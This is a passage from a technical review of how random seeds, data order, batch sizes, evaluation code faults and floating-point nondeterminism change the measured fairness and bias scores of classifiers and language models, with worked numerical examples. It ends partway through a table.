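On HateXplain, the balanced accuracy of DeBERTa-large stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across random seeds, but its equalized odds difference for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Several other models had a spread of 0.15 or more on the same task. On Jigsaw the spread was at most 0.05, probably because the dataset is larger, which the researchers suggest makes training more stable.

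Such changes can leave overall performance unchanged when errors move from one group to the other. Suppose a test set has 100 harmless posts that mention religion and 900 that don't. If changing the seed makes the model wrongly flag ten more of the posts that mention religion and ten fewer of the others, the gap in false positive rates changes by 11 points while balanced accuracy stays the same.

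The spread across seeds also makes it hard to compare models. When Baldini and colleagues looked at one version of each of the fourteen models, the best and worst equalized odds differences on HateXplain were 0.15 apart. Changing the seed changed DeBERTa-large's score by 0.19. A ranking of these models based on one run each could therefore mostly reflect luck. On Jigsaw, the models were 0.10 apart and seeds changed the score by at most half that, so a large difference between two models is less likely to be due to the seed.

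The same comparison helps in judging a mitigation method. Baldini and colleagues also adjusted the scores that a fine-tuned BERT model gave to Jigsaw comments, without retraining the model. The equalized odds difference for religion fell from 0.18 to 0.08, a bigger change than any they had seen from seeds on that dataset. For race it fell from 0.10 to 0.09, much less than seeds could change it. Both comparisons used the same trained model before and after the adjustment, so a difference in seeds can't explain the improvement. But the method might help more or less on a model trained with another seed.

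Researchers have published few comparisons of this kind for large language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive rather than social biases, attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning large models repeatedly. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) made such a comparison for a language model that processes speech, using six training runs that differed only in the seed. The model performed worst for Black speakers, and the spread of their results across seeds was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from a single run, which is the interval most papers would report. In 23 of 30 comparisons, the seed also changed the scores more than the compression setting that the researchers were studying.

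Some bias scores vary little with the seed. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model three times on each of two datasets and measured how far the model's internal representations of social groups shifted. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.003, though three runs give only a rough estimate. Because the score measures shifts in representations rather than counting decisions, a single changed prediction can't move it the way it moves an error rate.

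### Clinical notes and very small groups

In the largest experiment on text, *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) used doctors' and nurses' notes from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained classifiers on top of a version of BERT for medical text. One task was to predict from the first 48 hours of notes whether a patient would die in hospital. The others were to detect each of 25 conditions, such as shock or kidney failure. For each task they drew 1,000 pairs of seeds, one seed for the starting weights and one for the data order.

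They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The bias score for each group was the group's AUC minus the AUC for all patients.

Some seeds produced models too poor to use, so the most relevant results come from seeds whose validation AUC was within 0.01 of the best. Even among these, scores for detecting shock ranged from roughly 0.10 below the overall AUC to 0.05 above it, depending on the seed and the group. Scores for Asian, Hispanic and Black patients varied more than those for white patients. A developer comparing two of these models by validation AUC would have had no reason to prefer either, although one might look much worse for a minority group.

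It's less clear that one model was actually worse. The test data for the 25 conditions included 3,552 white patients but only 159 Hispanic and 95 Asian patients. About 7% of all patients had shock. If the share was similar among Asian patients, their AUC for shock depended on how the model ranked about seven people with shock, and moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.14.

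Amir and colleagues checked this by cutting every group in the test data to the size of the smallest. The scores of men and white patients then varied about as much as those of minority patients. They also compared each seed's bias scores on the validation data with its scores on the test data. For most tasks the correlation was very weak or absent, so how fair a seed appeared on one set of patients was little use for predicting how fair it would appear on another.

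This also explains what happened when they tried to reduce bias through their choice of seed. They used three rules that took groups into account: the highest average AUC across groups, the smallest average difference between groups and the whole, and the highest overall AUC after subtracting that difference. None gave a statistically significant improvement. The experiment tested only ways of choosing among seeds, although Ganesh and colleagues later cited it as a finding about bias mitigation techniques in general. It doesn't show whether methods that change the training data or objective would have worked.

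In an appendix, Amir and colleagues used 100 seeds to repeat part of a study by Zhang and colleagues that had counted the tasks with a significant gap between groups and noted which group each gap favoured. On average, 3.0 tasks had a significant gap in recall (the true positive rate) between men and women, and 67.8% of those favoured men, with a standard deviation between seeds of 25.2 percentage points. With so few significant gaps, one more or fewer can change which sex seems to have the advantage.

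The results for insurance were much steadier. On average, 15 tasks had a significant recall gap between patients on Medicare, the US public programme mainly for older people, and everyone else. Of these, 93.8% favoured the Medicare patients, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. A single seed would probably have been enough to show the direction of the gap.

### Separating starting weights from data order

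Seeds usually change several things at once, so experiments like these can't show which of them matters. Ganesh and colleagues changed the starting weights and the data order separately. Their main task was to use ten facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The data covered 195,665 people in California. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units for 300 epochs, using mini-batches of 128 people. They measured bias as the mean of the absolute gaps between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate.

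Researchers trained 50 networks with different starting weights and different data orders, 50 with different starting weights but the same data order, and 50 with different data orders but the same starting weights. The final bias scores varied about as much when only the data order changed as when both changed, but most of that variation disappeared when only the starting weights changed.

The researchers then tracked each network's bias score from epoch to epoch after accuracy had settled, and correlated these sequences for every pair of networks. A correlation near 1 means that the two networks' bias scores tended to rise and fall together.

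| Setting | Same order, different starting weights | Same starting weights, different order |
|---|---|---|
| Income, standard settings | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling in photographs | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Income, mini-batches of 16 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Income, 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Networks trained on the people in the same order had nearly the same rises and falls in bias, even when they started from different weights. When the order differed, these changes had almost nothing in common, even if the starting weights were identical. Stronger dropout weakened the pattern but did not remove it. The program reset its random number generator using the epoch number at the start of each epoch, so every run had the same sequence of dropout choices. The dropout row therefore doesn't measure how much the randomness of those choices affects bias.

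Ganesh and colleagues traced the instability to people who were rare in the training data. Women with high incomes were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, and their predictions were almost twice as likely as those of any other group to change at least once during the later epochs. Predictions for small groups are thus less stable, and each changed prediction also has a larger effect on the group's error rate.

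Next they tested how quickly batch order takes effect. They took 1,000 saved networks from different runs and epochs, whose bias scores varied widely, and trained all of them further on the same sequence of mini-batches. The longer the shared sequence, the closer the scores became. After one epoch, or 1,070 mini-batches, most of the variation had disappeared, even though each network had already trained for at least 100 epochs on its own.

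The last mini-batches had the most influence on bias. When the shared sequence came from the end of an epoch that had left another network with low bias, all the networks moved towards low bias, and a sequence from the end of a high-bias epoch moved them towards high bias. Mini-batches picked at random from those epochs also brought the networks' bias levels closer together, but the researchers could not predict what level they would reach.

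They could therefore change the bias score deliberately without adding or removing any data. They ran one extra epoch in which the final mini-batches contained equal numbers of women with high and low incomes, and put the remaining people earlier in the sequence. This reduced bias about as well as the established mitigation methods they tested. A final sequence with three low-income women for each high-income woman made bias worse than in ordinary training, while overall performance changed little. A developer could use the same method to make a model look fair in an evaluation. Another ordinary epoch would probably undo the effect, so any training record should include the number of epochs and the order of the last one.

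### Using epochs in place of runs

When Ganesh and colleagues extended one run to 3,000 epochs, the bias score kept fluctuating. They used this fluctuation to estimate the variation between seeds from a single run. If the order of the data in the last epoch largely determines the score, and the program reshuffles the data at every epoch, each epoch is rather like a new run. A team could save the model after each of the last 50 epochs and compute the bias score for each saved model, using about a fiftieth of the computation needed to train 50 models.

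To test the idea, they compared the scores of 200 separate runs with the scores from about 200 epochs of a single run. The two distributions looked alike. The largest difference between their cumulative curves (the share of scores below any given value) was 0.07, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.712. The paper wrongly describes this as the probability that both sets of scores came from the same distribution. The p-value means that a difference at least this large would be common if the distributions were the same. With 200 scores in each set, the curves would have to differ by about 0.14 to reach the usual 5% significance level, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

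The method still seems a reasonable first check for small networks that train for hundreds of epochs, but it is harder to apply to text classifiers. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned their models for one to three epochs, which leaves at most three saved models, and the earliest may be undertrained. Saving more often would give more models, but one saved halfway through a single epoch has been trained on only half the data, so its score also reflects how far training has progressed.

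*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) also gives reason to doubt that data order dominates in text. It separated the effects of starting weights and data order on four datasets from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests, and found that the two contributed about equally to the variation in performance. This was true even though only the last layers start with random weights in fine-tuning. A short training run may end before the network loses the influence of its starting weights.

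That experiment measured performance, not group gaps, and Ganesh and colleagues found that the two behave very differently. The question therefore still has no direct answer for bias in text. Baldini and colleagues changed the data order and the starting weights with one seed, while Amir and colleagues drew separate seeds for each but reported their combined effect. Researchers could answer it with fairly little compute by fine-tuning one model on a toxicity dataset 50 times with the order fixed and 50 times with the starting weights fixed, then comparing the spread of the gaps. Until someone does this, a developer who fixes only the data order shouldn't assume that this removes most of the variation in a text classifier's bias score.

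### How large the mini-batches are and who is in them

Mini-batch size affects how uneven the training updates are for a small group. Suppose 2% of the training comments are harmless comments about group A. The probability that a random mini-batch contains none of them is roughly 0.98 to the power of the batch size.

| Mini-batch size | Average number of these comments | Mini-batches with none |
|---|---|---|
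| 16 | 0.3 | 72% |
| 128 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 1,024 | 20.5 | almost none |

With a mini-batch size of 16, most mini-batches contain no harmless comments about group A, and an occasional one contains two or three. Larger mini-batches spread these comments more evenly across updates, so the last few updates of training should depend less on chance.

Ganesh and colleagues tried mini-batch sizes of 16, 128 and 1,024. Size 16 gave almost the same correlations as the standard size of 128, but made overall performance much less steady. At 1,024, the network learned more slowly and had not matched the usual performance after 1,000 epochs. They concluded that very large mini-batches are an inefficient way to stabilise bias scores. However, they kept the learning rate the same for every size, and developers often raise it for larger mini-batches, so their test doesn't rule out a better combination of size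 and learning rate. Since mini-batch size affects performance and the randomness of the updates, a training record should include both it and the learning rate.

A team can also control which groups appear in each mini-batch. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, use this as a mitigation method. In the simplest version, the aim is to give two groups the same true positive rate. Let c be the share of training examples that are truly positive. The program draws positive examples of group A with probability λ and positive examples of group B with probability c − λ. After each epoch it compares the model's errors on the two groups and adjusts λ by a small step α:

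If the model makes more errors on A's positive examples: λ becomes λ + α

If it makes more errors on B's positive examples: λ becomes λ − α

Under the paper's formula, the group with more errors appears more often in the next epoch, but the sentence that explains the formula reverses this rule. A programmer who followed the sentence would show the model more of the group it already handles well, and would probably widen the gap between the groups.

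Roh and colleagues tested the method with ten seeds on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, comparing men and women. Their bias score was the largest distance between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate. The method lowered it from 0.239 to 0.022 and left accuracy unchanged at 0.681. On the Adult census data, the score fell from 0.054 to 0.011 with almost no loss of accuracy. On artificial data, it fell from 0.115 to 0.012, but accuracy dropped from 0.885 to 0.855. The drop in bias on COMPAS is far too large to be an effect of seeds, since the standard deviation between runs was about 0.005.

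These experiments used logistic regression, a simple model whose training error normally has a single lowest point. Training therefore ends at nearly the same model whatever the order of the batches, so changing the seed had little effect. Results varied more with larger networks that predicted people's age from photographs. The equalized odds score for race fell from 0.311 to 0.220 for one network and from 0.294 to 0.202 for another, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.016 to 0.053. When Ganesh and colleagues trained neural networks with FairBatch, bias still varied widely from run to run. Neither paper tested FairBatch on text.

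Roh and colleagues present FairBatch as a change to the single line of code that selects the mini-batches, which would usually count as a training detail. Someone who tries to reproduce the result with an ordinary data loader would leave out the whole method without getting an error message. The value of α also matters, and the researchers chose it separately for each dataset by testing candidates between 0.0001 and 0.05 on the training data.

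### Differences that begin in pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments usually start from one published model, so they miss any variation from the run that produced that model. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, looked at this earlier stage. They used five copies of BERT from the MultiBERTs, a public set of models pretrained with different seeds. BERT learns by filling in missing words, so they gave it sentences with a blank at the start, such as "___ is a nurse", for 923 professions. The bias score for each profession was

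r = P("he") / P("she")

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. A score of 1 means that the model finds both equally likely.

For each copy of BERT, they averaged the scores over the later part of training, when its general performance had stopped improving much. They then checked whether the same professions scored as more male in each copy. The correlation between pairs of copies was about 0.60, and always above 0.40. Squaring 0.60 gives 0.36, so the scores from one copy account for only about a third of the variation in another's. A researcher could list the professions that "BERT" most strongly associates with men and get a noticeably different list from another copy trained on the same text.

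The scores also changed within a single pretraining run. Tang and Jiang tracked each profession's score through the second half of training for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The standard deviation over time was at least 21% of the average score for every profession and reached 95% for one. Neither how often a profession appeared in books nor the model's confidence in its pronouns explained the fluctuations.

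The correlation of 0.60 is another reason to be cautious about replacing runs with epochs. Tang and Jiang averaged each copy's scores over several points in time, which should have removed much of the short-term fluctuation. If the copies differed only because of their most recent mini-batches, these averages should have agreed more closely. The copies probably also had lasting differences, which repeated measurements of one copy would not reveal. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that such differences exist, although it did not measure bias. It pretrained language models that differed only in their starting weights or only in their data order, and in both cases a classifier could distinguish the models by their output.

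Tang and Jiang warn that their scores come from one type of sentence and don't directly predict bias in actual use. The two models are also much smaller than current ones and work differently from chat models, which generate text one token at a time.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the evidence to models of that kind. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and by adding 45 new runs to five existing ones obtained ten seeds for each size. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the data order. They also changed the training sequences themselves, because the software shuffled whole documents before joining them and cutting them into equal lengths.

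Accuracy on general language tests was mostly consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest model size. In those two runs, training error suddenly jumped and final accuracy was clearly worse. Someone who had trained only one of those two models would have drawn wrong conclusions about that size as a whole.

Models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they pick the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. One model could therefore give many more stereotyped answers than another with the same accuracy.

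The gender bias scores varied a great deal between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect, but did not check, that the variation comes more from the tests, which are small and contain some poor questions, than from real differences between the models. A larger and better test could settle this, since random errors in the questions would tend to average out and real differences between models would remain. Either way, a different seed could have given a different published score for a model with the same name.

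### Word embeddings are steadier

Word-association scores are less sensitive to seeds, at least for static embeddings, which represent a word by the same numbers in every sentence. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained such embeddings with two common algorithms on three collections of text, using 32 seeds for each combination. One of their three scoring rules compares a word w with a male word m and a female word f:

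score = cos(w, m) − cos(w, f)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher when two lists of numbers point in more similar directions. The researchers used 23 pairs of gendered words and measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that remains the same from seed to seed. Most words and most pairs had values above 0.6. With one algorithm trained on Wikipedia text, only 0.1% of the vocabulary fell below 0.5, and only one of the 10,000 most common English words did.

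The contrast with BERT is real but smaller than the papers' descriptions suggest. Du and colleagues cite a guideline that counts intraclass correlations between 0.5 and 0.75 as moderate, and they call anything above 0.6 acceptable, whereas Tang and Jiang describe a correlation of about 0.60 as a considerable difference between runs. The two statistics also aren't interchangeable. For a single word, the intraclass correlation measures whether the pattern across the 23 gender pairs repeats from seed to seed, while the BERT correlation measures whether the pattern across professions does. The consistency of the gender pairs is a closer match to the BERT correlation, because it measures whether a pair gives the same pattern of scores across many words.

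Averaging probably explains part of the steadiness. An embedding summarises every occurrence of a word in the training text, and researchers usually average its score over many gender pairs, while the BERT score depends on two probabilities in one sentence. Rare words are less consistent, which fits this explanation because their embeddings summarise fewer occurrences. Pairs of singular words such as "boy" and "girl" also gave more consistent scores than plurals such as "boys" and "girls".

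For embeddings, the choice of scoring rule is a bigger concern than the seed. Du and colleagues found that their three rules agreed poorly for most words, even with scores averaged over all 32 seeds. Running more seeds would make each rule's average score more precise but would not make the rules agree better.

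## Batches for validation and test data

Programs usually process validation and test texts in batches too, because modern hardware can handle many texts at once. An evaluation batch is a mini-batch used only for measuring, so its size should not affect the result. If a finished model's bias score changes with the evaluation batch size, the cause is either a fault in the code or rounding in the arithmetic. Training batches help determine the model itself, although *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that their size had only a slight and inconsistent effect on bias scores for images.

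Several of these faults are easy to demonstrate on paper, but published cases where someone traced a bias score for text to the evaluation batch size are much harder to find. The closest evidence comes from census records, padding that researchers deliberately mishandled, and tests of when small language models refuse requests.

### Averaging over batches

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 of 10 harmless comments about group A in one batch and 1 of 2 in the next. Averaging the two batch rates, 10% and 50%, gives 30%. Pooling the counts from the whole test set gives 2 of 12, or 16.7%. If the false positive rate for group B is 10%, the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points with averaging and 6.7 with pooling.

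Let n be the number of harmless comments about the group in a batch, r the false positive rate in that batch, and B the number of batches. Then:

Batch average = (1/B) × Σ r

Pooled rate = Σ (n × r) / Σ n

The batch average gives the two comments about group A in the second batch as much weight as the ten in the first. Weighting each batch by its total size does not fix this, because both batches may hold 64 comments however few of them are about group A. That weighting gives the correct accuracy, so a team that tests its code only on accuracy won't notice the problem.

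When the comments are in random order, these errors tend to cancel over many batches, and the averaged rate is noisy but roughly right. Averaging absolute gaps is worse. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about either group, and the test set has 200 harmless comments about A and 2,000 about B. The absolute gap over the whole test set averages about 1.8 points, as calculated earlier. If the code instead splits the test set into 20 batches, each with 10 comments about A and 100 about B, and averages their absolute gaps, the result is about 8 points. The inflation that Lum and colleagues described now occurs within every batch, where the groups are smaller. A larger test set does not help if the batches stay the same size, because the average only settles closer to 8 points.

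*fairret* (2023), which introduced a software library for training fairer models, tested how batch size affects a measure of bias, using one biased classifier and 39,133 people from US census data. The measure combined each group's distance from the overall rate of positive predictions into one number. It was computed for everyone at once and then as an average over batches of different sizes. Small batches overstated the value for the full dataset, and the average came close to that value only from about 1,024 people per batch. The right size for another dataset depends on how rare its smallest group is. The measure was one used in training, and the data weren't text, but the same arithmetic applies to a toxicity classifier.

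Batch gaps can also be too small. Suppose one batch comes from a heated discussion and contains 90 harmless comments about A and 10 about B, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of each. The next batch comes from a calmer discussion and contains 10 harmless comments about A and 90 about B, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of each. The gap is zero in both batches, but the pooled rates are 19 in 100 for A and 11 in 100 for B, a gap of 8 percentage points.

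Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, proved a limit on how far the two can diverge in this direction. Let p be group A's share of the relevant comments in the whole test set, Δ the largest difference between p and A's share in any batch, and R the highest rate for either group in any batch. If the gap in every batch is below ε, then

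pooled gap ≤ ε + Δ × R × (1/p + 1/(1 − p))

In the example, this limit is loose because it allows a pooled gap of up to 32 points. It is mainly useful for showing that if every batch has the same mix of groups, Δ is zero and the pooled gap cannot exceed ε. The paper adds that the average batch gap then equals the pooled gap, but this is true only if the same group has the higher rate in every batch. The 20 batches described earlier all have the same mix, yet their average gap is about 8 points and their pooled gap is about 1.8 points.

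To check for this fault, a team can save the ID, group, true label and prediction for every text, and compute the score once from the total counts. It can then run its usual evaluation code on the same saved predictions with batch sizes of 16 and 256. Since the predictions are fixed, any difference between the scores must come from the way the code combines the batches.

### Batches with no members of a group

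If 200 of 10,000 test comments are harmless comments about group A, a random batch of 64 contains 1.3 of them on average, and about 27% of batches contain none. The false positive rate is undefined in a batch with none, and the result depends on the programming language and on how the programmer handled division by zero. The table adds a batch with no such comments to the earlier example, so the false positive counts for group A are 1 of 10, 0 of 0 and 1 of 2.

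| How the code treats the empty batch | Rate for group A | Gap to group B (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary division in Python | The program stops with an error | None |
| Mean of an empty list in NumPy or PyTorch | "Not a number" | "Not a number" |
| Skip the batch | 30% | 20 points |
| Enter zero, or add a tiny constant to the denominator | 20% | 10 points |
| Pool the counts | 16.7% | 6.7 points |

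"Not a number" is riskier than an error message because it can disappear unnoticed. A program may use Python's max function to find the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps. If one gap is 0.05 and the other is "not a number", max returns whichever comes first, so the problem is visible only if the programmer put the "not a number" gap first.

Entering zero is more harmful because it always pushes the rate down. Suppose the true false positive rate is 10% for both groups, and harmless comments about A make up 2% of the test set, while those about B make up 20%. At an evaluation batch size of 16, about 72% of batches have no harmless comment about A, so A's averaged rate falls to 2.8%, while B's falls only to 9.7%. The classifier then appears to favour A by 7 percentage points. At batch size 64, the false advantage is 2.7 points. This rule understates the false positive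 rate more for rarer groups.

*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) avoids empty groups during training by adding examples to a batch until each group has at least two. The paper proves that this biases the estimated prediction loss. When a batch needs extra examples, the last one added always comes from a group that had too few, so batches contain too many members of rare groups. An evaluation program that used this rule could misstate overall accuracy for the same reason.

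The three batches in the table are a convenient test because the correct answer is known to be 16.7%. A team can also print the number of batches in which each group was missing. If any group was missing from a batch, averages over batches are unreliable.

### Lost and repeated texts

Data loaders, the programs that assemble batches, often have an option to drop an incomplete last batch. With the option on, a loader that splits 1,000 texts into batches of 64 produces 15 full batches and drops the remaining 40 texts. With batches of 32, it produces 31 and drops 8. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, keeps the last batch by default. Programmers often turn the option on for training, where a very small batch can cause an erratic update, and then reuse the same loader for testing.

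If the texts are in random order, each group loses about 4% of its members at batch size 64, which usually matters little. But many files are sorted by group. Suppose the last 50 texts are the only harmless comments about group A. Of these, 42 remain at batch size 32 but only ten at batch size 64, too few for a usable false positive rate. Overall accuracy barely changes, since the test set shrinks by at most 4%.

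Texts can also be counted twice when several processors share the work. By default, PyTorch's standard tool for dividing data between processors repeats some texts so that every processor gets the same number. With 1,000 texts and 16 processors, each processor gets 63 texts, so eight texts are counted twice.

Dropped or repeated batches are easy to catch by checking that the saved predictions contain every ID exactly once and that the number of texts for each group and label matches the original file. Nobody appears to have traced a published bias score to either fault, but few papers publish the counts needed to detect one.

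### Predictions that depend on the rest of the batch

Some mistakes change the model's predictions, so a team can count everything correctly and still get a different score. The most common of these mistakes involve padding. A batch goes into a language model as a rectangular table with one row per text, so the program fills the shorter rows with meaningless padding tokens. An attention mask marks these tokens so that the model leaves them out of its calculations. Without the mask, the model treats the padding as part of the text. How much padding a text gets depends on the longest text in its batch, and larger batches are more likely to include a very long one. If comments about one group tend to be short, they will get more padding than the others.

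In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) simulated this mistake in ten language models by putting up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and having the models process them as real input. For Llama-3.1-8B, they also measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, some of which lack the information needed to answer them. The bias score for age fell as padding increased. For physical appearance, the score on the unanswerable questions rose as padding increased to 16 tokens, then fell.

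One question described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text didn't include enough information to tell. Without padding, the model chose the grandfather. With one or two padding tokens, it correctly answered that this couldn't be determined, and with 16 it chose the grandson.

This is the closest evidence on text, but the researchers removed the protection deliberately, so their results don't show how often published bias scores contain the error. The researchers also don't compare the changes with the variation between repeated runs, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise. The mistake is familiar, and Himelstein and colleagues list three versions of it: leaving out the attention mask in Hugging Face's transformers library, padding on the wrong side in models that generate text, and using the end-of-text marker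 as padding.

Length limits can also depend on batch size. A program that saves memory by capping each batch at 8,192 tokens limits each text to 128 tokens at batch size 64 and 512 at batch size 16. An insult between tokens 129 and 512 then reaches the model only at the smaller batch size. Padding every text to the length of the longest one instead removes no tokens.

A third mistake is to leave the model in training mode. Dropout then keeps switching off random units, so the same text gets a different score each time. Batch normalization, a layer found in some older text classifiers and many image models, causes a subtler problem. In training mode it rescales each internal value x using the other items in the batch:

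new x = (x − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

A comment's score therefore depends on the other comments in its batch. Suppose an internal value that raises the toxicity score averages 2 for comments about group A and 0 for comments about group B. In mixed batches, the value stays higher for comments about A. If the file is sorted by group, the layer subtracts 2 from the value for every comment about A and nothing for those about B, and a real gap between the groups' scores can disappear. In normal use, the layer applies a mean and standard deviation stored during training, so the other comments in the batch do not affect the score.

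Some mitigation methods deliberately make predictions depend on the batch. Troxell and colleagues add a final layer that adjusts all the predictions in a batch until the gap between groups is within a chosen limit. For small batches, they use a softer correction that also depends on earlier batches. The same person can then receive a different prediction if the batch or the order changes. Any evaluation of such a method has to report the evaluation batch size and order as part of the method.

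A few comparisons will expose the accidental faults. Running the same batch twice reveals active dropout. Running a short text alone and then with a very long one reveals errors in padding or length limits. Changing the other texts in the batch while keeping their lengths the same reveals batch normalization. The team should compare the model's scores before applying a threshold, because a shift from 0.31 to 0.42 indicates a fault but doesn't change the label at a threshold of 0.5.

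### Choosing a checkpoint or threshold

Validation scores influence the published result even when they aren't reported. In FairPrep, for example, the user selects the best model by its validation scores, and Schelter and colleagues compute test scores only for that model. A team that averages scores over validation batches can therefore select a different model than it would by pooling the validation data, even if it pools the test data correctly.

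The table compares two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. It shows how many harmless comments about group A each one wrongly flagged.

| Checkpoint | First batch | Second batch | Batch average | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 30% | 16.7% |
| Later | 3 of 10 | 0 of 2 | 15% | 25% |

If both checkpoints have a false positive rate of 10% for group B, the batch averages give a gap of 20 points for the earlier checkpoint and 5 points for the later one, so the team keeps the later one. With pooling, the gaps are 6.7 and 15 points, so the team would keep the earlier one.

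Averaging gaps over batches can also mislead a team choosing a threshold. The earlier classifier treats both groups alike, and each batch has 10 harmless comments about A and 100 about B. When the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments, the average absolute gap per batch is about 8 points. Raising the threshold until it wrongly flags only 2% lowers the average to about 3 points. There was no real gap to begin with, and the score improves only because rates close to zero vary less. A team that chose its threshold this way would miss more toxic comments without making the classifier fairer. Lum and colleagues warn that inflated bias scores can lead developers to give up more accuracy than they need to.

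To check a past choice of checkpoint and threshold, the team can pool the saved validation predictions for each candidate and see whether the same one ranks first. This requires keeping the predictions of the rejected candidates too.

### Why batch size can change a language model's answer

Even correct code can produce slightly different numbers at different batch sizes. Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each addition. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 becomes 1,250. As a result, the order of additions matters. In the format that Python normally uses:

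(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

These examples come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. It explains how the order of the additions comes to depend on batch size. A language model's calculations consist largely of long sums, which a graphics processor divides among many cores. If the batch is large enough to keep all the cores busy, each core computes whole sums. Otherwise, the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, so the last digits of the results can differ for the same text.

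Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. The article uses this to show that cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed for inconsistent results, are usually not the cause. The batch size does vary, because a server processes together requests that arrive at about the same time. Users cannot see or control this.

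Most of these differences have no effect. At temperature zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness, a language model always chooses the token with the highest score. But if two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digits of their scores can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

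The company then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. Its batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each text in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the same approach.

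Higher precision is another remedy. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan et al. (2025) store the model's weights in 16 bits to save memory but do all the calculations in 32 bits. The order of additions can still vary, but the rounding errors are much smaller and rarely change which token ranks highest.

### How often the answer changes

Changes in a model's decisions matter more for a bias score than changes in its wording. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batch conditions change a model's decision to refuse. Three small language models received the same prompts at temperature zero under different batch conditions, with batch sizes from 1 to 32. An automatic scorer found a changed label for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and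 reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine. Most of the others were scoring errors, for example when a model had worded its refusal differently. That reduces the rate to about 0.16%, though this figure rests on one person's judgement.

In a larger comparison of 15 models, safety prompts were no more likely to change than ordinary questions. The rate for safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. These figures come from automatic scoring, which had overcounted in the first experiment.

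Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed before. 22 labels changed again with standard software, and none changed with batch-invariant kernels. The prompts were chosen because they were unstable, so 22 in 55 is not a typical rate, but the result is good evidence that the order of additions caused these changes.

Another experiment kept the batch size at eight, varied which other requests were in the batch, and found no overall effect. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that what matters is batch size, not the content of the other requests. But the experiment could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, about thirty times the corrected rate of 0.16%, and the software confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes between safe and unsafe answers, 28 were towards unsafe ones, so a small effect remains possible.

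The safety prompts included questions from BBQ, but the published rates combine them with harmful requests, so the effect on a bias score has to be estimated. With 200 prompts about a group, a rate of 0.16% would change about one answer in every three measurements, and each change would move the group's rate by half a point. A rate of 2.39% would change about five answers, moving the group's rate by up to 2.4 points if all the changes went in the same direction. In most audits, the effect of batch size would therefore be smaller than the sampling error, but it could still matter for a fragile model or a claim about a very small gap.

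These rates also depend on text length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on texts of fixed lengths, first individually and then in batches. At each token, they recorded the score difference between the top two candidates for the next token. The table shows how often batching changed that difference at all.

| Batch size | 256 tokens | 288 tokens | 320 tokens | 384 tokens | 512 tokens |
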